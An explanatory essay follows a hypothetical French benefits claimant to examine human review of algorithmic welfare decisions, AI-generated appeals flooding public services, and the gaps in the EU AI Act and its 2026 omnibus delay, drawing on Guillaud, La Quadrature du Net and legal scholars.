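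The criticism also applies more to some systems than to others. Guillaud cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's view that an attendant is a reasonable safeguard at an automatic gate, because the system is simple and the attendant can see that someone is stuck. Nadia's case is much closer to the gate than to a complex model. An official could settle it in minutes if they could see her payslips next to the employer's declarations and had the power to correct the figure. If they saw only the total, they could only confirm that it exceeds the limit. Even full access may not be enough to review a risk score, because the score is a probability and there is no document like a payslip to check it against.

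Reliable automation can also make human reviewers worse. Guillaud cites Aloisi, who recalls a 1983 article in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge showed that automation can leave people with harder tasks than before. The more dependable an automatic pilot is, the less practice the human pilot gets for the emergency in which it fails. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers make a mistake when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, assuming that each will make up for what the other lacks. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Better Together Argument" and find it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They find it just as over-optimistic to argue that machines should decide because humans are so bad at it, which is a useful reply to those who defend automation as a protection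 against arbitrary clerks.

Aloisi's last complaint, which Guillaud singles out as pertinent, is that the person in the loop is expected to correct complex systems and powerful organisations alone, without any collective actor taking part. This seems the strongest point in the article. The official who corrects Nadia's file has no particular reason to ask whether her employer's payroll software duplicated a month for 300 other people, but a union or a claimants' association would.

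In his review of Ben Green's book, Guillaud sums up Green's proposal as a move from the human in the loop to the algorithm in the loop. Green starts from the decision that people have to make and asks whether a calculation would help them make it, whereas the usual approach is to build an automated process and then look for somewhere to put a person. Guillaud illustrates the general method with a story from the book. Boston's emergency services wanted faster response times, and the obvious project was an algorithm to position ambulances. Green found in the data that many call-outs were for social services that ambulance crews were not equipped to provide. The city created a dedicated team for those calls, which freed ambulances for medical emergencies.

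At the CAF, this might mean a tool that points out duplicate salary entries to the official handling an appeal. Putting the person first doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. In 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people used a risk score to help them predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. The participants did worse than the score alone and were poor at telling when it was wrong. An official reviewing Nadia's appeal has an advantage over them because payslips can settle the question.

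### Getting the decision changed, and the flood of appeals

If the CAF rejects Nadia's appeal, or does not reply within two months, which counts as a rejection, she can go to the administrative court. Since a 2019 ruling by the Conseil d'État, a judge hearing a case about a refused benefit of this kind works out what the claimant is entitled to and does not examine flaws in the decision itself, such as a missing notice about the algorithm. Nadia can therefore win with her payslips even if nobody ever explains the software, but the CAF also faces little consequence in such a case for failing to explain it. When the case is about a demand for repayment, the judge also checks that the procedure was proper, which is how the claimant in Cergy-Pontoise won in 2022.

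Few people go to court, partly because writing an appeal takes effort. AI has made writing one much easier. In his article of 19 November 2026, Guillaud cites examples from The Economist. For about €50, a British service called Objector AI analyses planning documents, drafts legal objections to a housing project and writes a speech for the public meeting. Another, Pelp, writes letters contesting parking fines. Britain's welfare ministry uses AI to process claims and detect fraud, and claimants use chatbots to write their claims.

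The term for what may follow, "agentic flooding", comes from Chris Schmitz, a researcher in Berlin. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They considered 2,288 services in twelve countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a surge. Nineteen concerned courts and legal services, and nine concerned benefits and social protection. In 87% of the cases, the surge occurred because chatbots produce sophisticated legal text cheaply. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

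Guillaud presents flooding as already under way, and the paper describes it as likely. But its method can't show how much of the growth AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The strain so far has mostly been moderate. There was no evidence that claimants in the German courts had become more likely to win.

"Flooding" is also a loaded word, since some of these people may be asking for what they are owed. Guillaud cites a report in The Economist that Britons could claim some £20 billion more in benefits than they do. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain paperwork that keeps claims down. The chatbot didn't create the problem if a service can cope only because half of those entitled to it give up.

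Longer letters are a drawback, however. Guillaud relays one study in which AI-written texts made a better impression than others, and another in which people's own simpler language helped officials to see what they needed, while AI's roundabout prose took more attention and time. Nadia's best appeal is probably two sentences and a payslip, but a chatbot might well give her six pages.

Governments can quickly make it harder to apply by charging fees, limiting the number of requests or requiring appointments in person. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Governments can also use AI to process the requests, as they did in 21 of the 84 cases, mostly for a single step. Guillaud compares the likely result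 to recruitment, where AI systems already respond to other AI systems, and asks what happens when the CAF's AI agent runs out of tokens, the units in which providers charge for AI. He also asks whether there is a risk of an automated state without recourse.

That risk exists even in France, where a person must rule on an administrative appeal. An official with 200 machine-written appeals to decide in a day, each with a machine-written summary and a suggested answer, would formally satisfy the rule but have about as much influence as Aloisi's airline clerk. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could be extended to this case because the official would be drawing strongly on the suggestion, but someone would have to bring a challenge and show how the office works in practice.

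It would be better to prevent many of these appeals. The CAF could show Nadia the twelve monthly figures before it decides and ask her whether they are right. She would spot the duplicate and correct one line, without needing a lawyer or a chatbot. Schmitz and colleagues favour structured forms because they are easier to process than free text. Claimants whose problem doesn't fit the form will still need an official with the time to read a letter.

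## What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover Nadia's refusal, even though a program decides whether she gets help with the rent. The Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that infer from the data they receive how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote. The program that refused Nadia adds up twelve months of salary and compares the total with a limit, which involves no inference. Because the Act covers only AI, it has the blind spot that Guillaud and Marcou warned of in 2017.

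The CNAF's risk score is a better test of the Act, though Guillaud appears to have written little on the subject. He comes closest in two articles from late 2026. On 17 November he asked why the regulator was so "obnubilé" (obsessed) with adding human control to algorithmic decisions. Relaying the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, he wrote that the human in the loop, who appears in "toutes les réglementations européennes" (all European regulations), resembles an all-knowing supervisor with power over every system. On 3 December he called audits the least bad option. These remarks fit the AI Act well, but they address a style of regulation rather than the Act itself. The more specific criticisms come from La Quadrature du Net and legal scholars.

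### Risk levels and dates

The lawyer Etienne Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, describes the Act as a pyramid. Banned uses are at the top and everyday uses are at the bottom, where the main duty is not to pass off a machine's work as a person's. The high-risk uses in between are legal but carry strict duties. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, border control and public benefits.

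A system on that list can still be exempt from the duties. Under Article 6(3), it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for someone's assessment. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it into service, makes this judgement itself, but it can never exempt a system that profiles people.

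These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package known as the digital omnibus, delayed them by sixteen months.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including the ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; formally, the rights to complain and to an explanation |
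| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for public authorities' older systems, unless a significant redesign brings them forward |

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervision. Wery also mentions companies' complaints about cost and the worry that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Missing standards are a fair reason to wait, but competitiveness doesn't explain why a benefits office's duties should be delayed, since it has no foreign competitors.

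The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation. But that right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so for now it covers almost nothing. The practical change in August 2026 was that people must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, a requirement Wery (2026) sets out in *Intelligence artificielle : à partir du 2 août 2026, la transparence devient obligatoire*.

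### Oversight without a measure of success

Aloisi complained that naming a supervisor does not prove fairness, and Guillaud adds that a person having limited control does not prove that a human is in charge.

The Act requires human supervision of high-risk systems to be more than nominal. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that supervisors can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too readily, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The airline clerk in Aloisi's story had no such authority, so an employer who assigned a clerk like that to supervise a high-risk system would violate Article 26.

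But the criticism is right about results, because no article specifies how many errors a supervisor should catch, or how much more often a system may target single mothers than other claimants. The provider must look for bias and reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A fund could therefore record that its score mostly flags poor households, decide that this is acceptable, and still meet the documentation requirements. Discrimination law would still apply, and a court could use the documents as evidence, much as La Quadrature has used the CNAF's internal study. Probably the best defence of leaving out a numerical limit is that a single one would be hard to write for uses as different as recruitment and border control.

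### Who checks the providers

In May 2024, when governments gave the Act their final approval, La Quadrature du Net described it as based largely on self-regulation and riddled with exemptions. In a Cambridge handbook chapter on the Act, the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung similarly argued that many of its key provisions delegate regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress.

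The Act's text supports this criticism for benefits systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor. The provider of any other listed system checks the system itself and signs a declaration that it complies.

Guillaud uses Facebook to show that a provider's assurances can be unreliable. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers discriminate. The company kept insisting that it had solved the problem, but each new outside audit found more evidence that it hadn't. When it settled with the US Justice Department in 2022, it paid only $115,000, but it also had to remove the feature and accept regular independent audits. Guillaud concludes that audits are slow and that the companies they expose are barely punished. These weaknesses are a reason to give auditors more power, but the Act allows a benefits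 system to go into service before any outsider has tested it.

The exemption for systems without significant risk depends even more on the provider's honesty. A provider that exempts itself must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU register. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the Commission tried and failed to abolish this registration. The omnibus did delete the entry in which the provider had to summarise its grounds. Readers of the register will see which condition the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition is met. National authorities can still demand the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Each country decides whether its public bodies can face fines.

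### Police, borders and complaints

La Quadrature's criticism of the Act's exemptions is strongest on policing. The Act does not cover national security. It bans live facial recognition by police in public places, but countries may authorise it to find certain victims, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, but lawmakers can waive this for police and border work if they consider the rule disproportionate. Police and migration systems go into a part of the register that only the Commission and national authorities can read.

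The police can reasonably keep secret where they are looking for someone, but knowing a system's name and purpose rarely helps anyone evade it. An association also can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Guillaud does not seem to have made this criticism of the Act, though his 2021 example of police facial recognition supports it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave people affected by AI no right to complain and no right to an explanation. The final text includes weak versions of both. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national supervisory authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can go to court if the data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint or to report on its progress within three months.

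Article 85 does let organisations as well as individuals complain, which suits Guillaud's view of associations. La Quadrature could therefore report a system in its own name, without finding a claimant willing to come forward.

### A benefits-fraud score under the Act

The CNAF score is probably an AI system, because its weightings come from statistics on past cases, not from rules written by officials. The European Union mentions eligibility and risk-scoring tools in its 2026 amendments when it discusses bias in AI systems. The CNAF could counter that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list logistic regression, the usual method behind a score made of odds ratios, among established techniques that fall outside the definition. This argument is not strong, because the passage is about mathematical optimisation and guidelines don't bind the courts. It would also be perverse to exempt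 a score because its formula is simple. Rudin and Kayser-Bril want authorities to choose simple models, but a simple formula doesn't make an unjustified inspection any better for the household.

The score is also probably high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The recitals include systems for determining whether recipients are legitimately entitled to their benefits, which is the purpose of the CNAF's checks, although the CNAF could argue that its score only selects the files to check. It could not avoid the high-risk classification by claiming that the score only prepares an inspector's work, because scoring households on their circumstances is profiling.

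Software that selects taxpayers for audit has no equivalent entry in Annex III, and under the recitals, administrative work by tax authorities does not count as law enforcement. On paper, the Act protects benefit claimants better than taxpayers, which is the reverse of the imbalance Guillaud complains about.

The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, with no grace period for older systems, so the CNAF's score could already be illegal. In its guidelines on banned practices, the Commission discusses an agency that predicts benefit fraud from facts with no apparent relevance to it, such as a spouse's nationality or an internet connection, but it accepts the use of lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. Most of the score's known variables, such as income, benefits and family situation, seem acceptable, so a claimant would do better to argue discrimination than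 to rely on the ban.

If the Act's duties applied to the score, a claimant could expect the following:

- The CAF would have to tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them (Article 26).
- They could read an entry in the public register describing the score's purpose, the data it uses and how it works in outline (Article 49).
- They could read a summary of the impact assessment, in which the authority must identify the groups affected and the likely harms before first using the system (Article 27).
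- They could ask what part the score played in a decision that seriously affected them, and what the main elements of that decision were (Article 86).

The last of these might be disappointing, because if an inspector finds an overpayment, the CAF can say that it is reclaiming the money on the basis of the inspector's findings and not the score. French judges have usually accepted that reasoning. The claimant would have to argue that the check was itself a decision with serious effects, which is easier if the CAF suspended their benefits during the check. None of these duties would oblige the CNAF to stop scoring people or to publish its weightings, though it has already published them.

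The claimant may also have to wait until August 2030. The CNAF put its current model into service in January 2026, so the model benefits from the grace period for older public systems. The original Act would also have given it until 2030, but the omnibus changed the effect of a redesign. The CNAF plans to keep both its formulas until March 2027. Under the old timetable, dropping one of them after that might have counted as a significant change and brought the duties into force immediately, but now only a change made on or after 2 December 2027 can do so.

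### What the Act adds to the GDPR

Defenders of the Act can fairly answer that it was never meant to do all of this alone. It is closer to product safety law, which aims to make a system acceptable before it reaches anyone, while the GDPR gives individuals rights over what happens to their data. Article 2(7), which the omnibus reworded, preserves the GDPR, so claimants keep their rights under it. Even a critic can see some value in the Act. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly produced ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts.

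The Act's additions are useful. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the Act also covers decision support, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding an employee at the end of the process. The register would also give associations a starting point, which in France they have had to build themselves.

This defence depends on the GDPR staying as strong as it is, but half of the omnibus that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would amend it. The other half covers AI. The French Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* describes hurried negotiations on the AI half, to postpone the duties before they took effect, and warns in its subtitle of a risk to citizens' digital rights. La Quadrature told the Assemblée nationale that the omnibus was particularly worrying and that it wanted stronger enforcement of the existing rules. It said that businesses had also predicted that the GDPR would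 hold back innovation, and that those fears had not come true. On 19 November 2026, a coalition including the French human rights league (LDH) appealed to EU lawmakers not to sacrifice rights to simplification, in the statement *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*.

One of the Commission's proposed changes would let an organisation refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A benefits office might try to use this rule against Nadia, who wants her salary records because she is appealing against a refusal.
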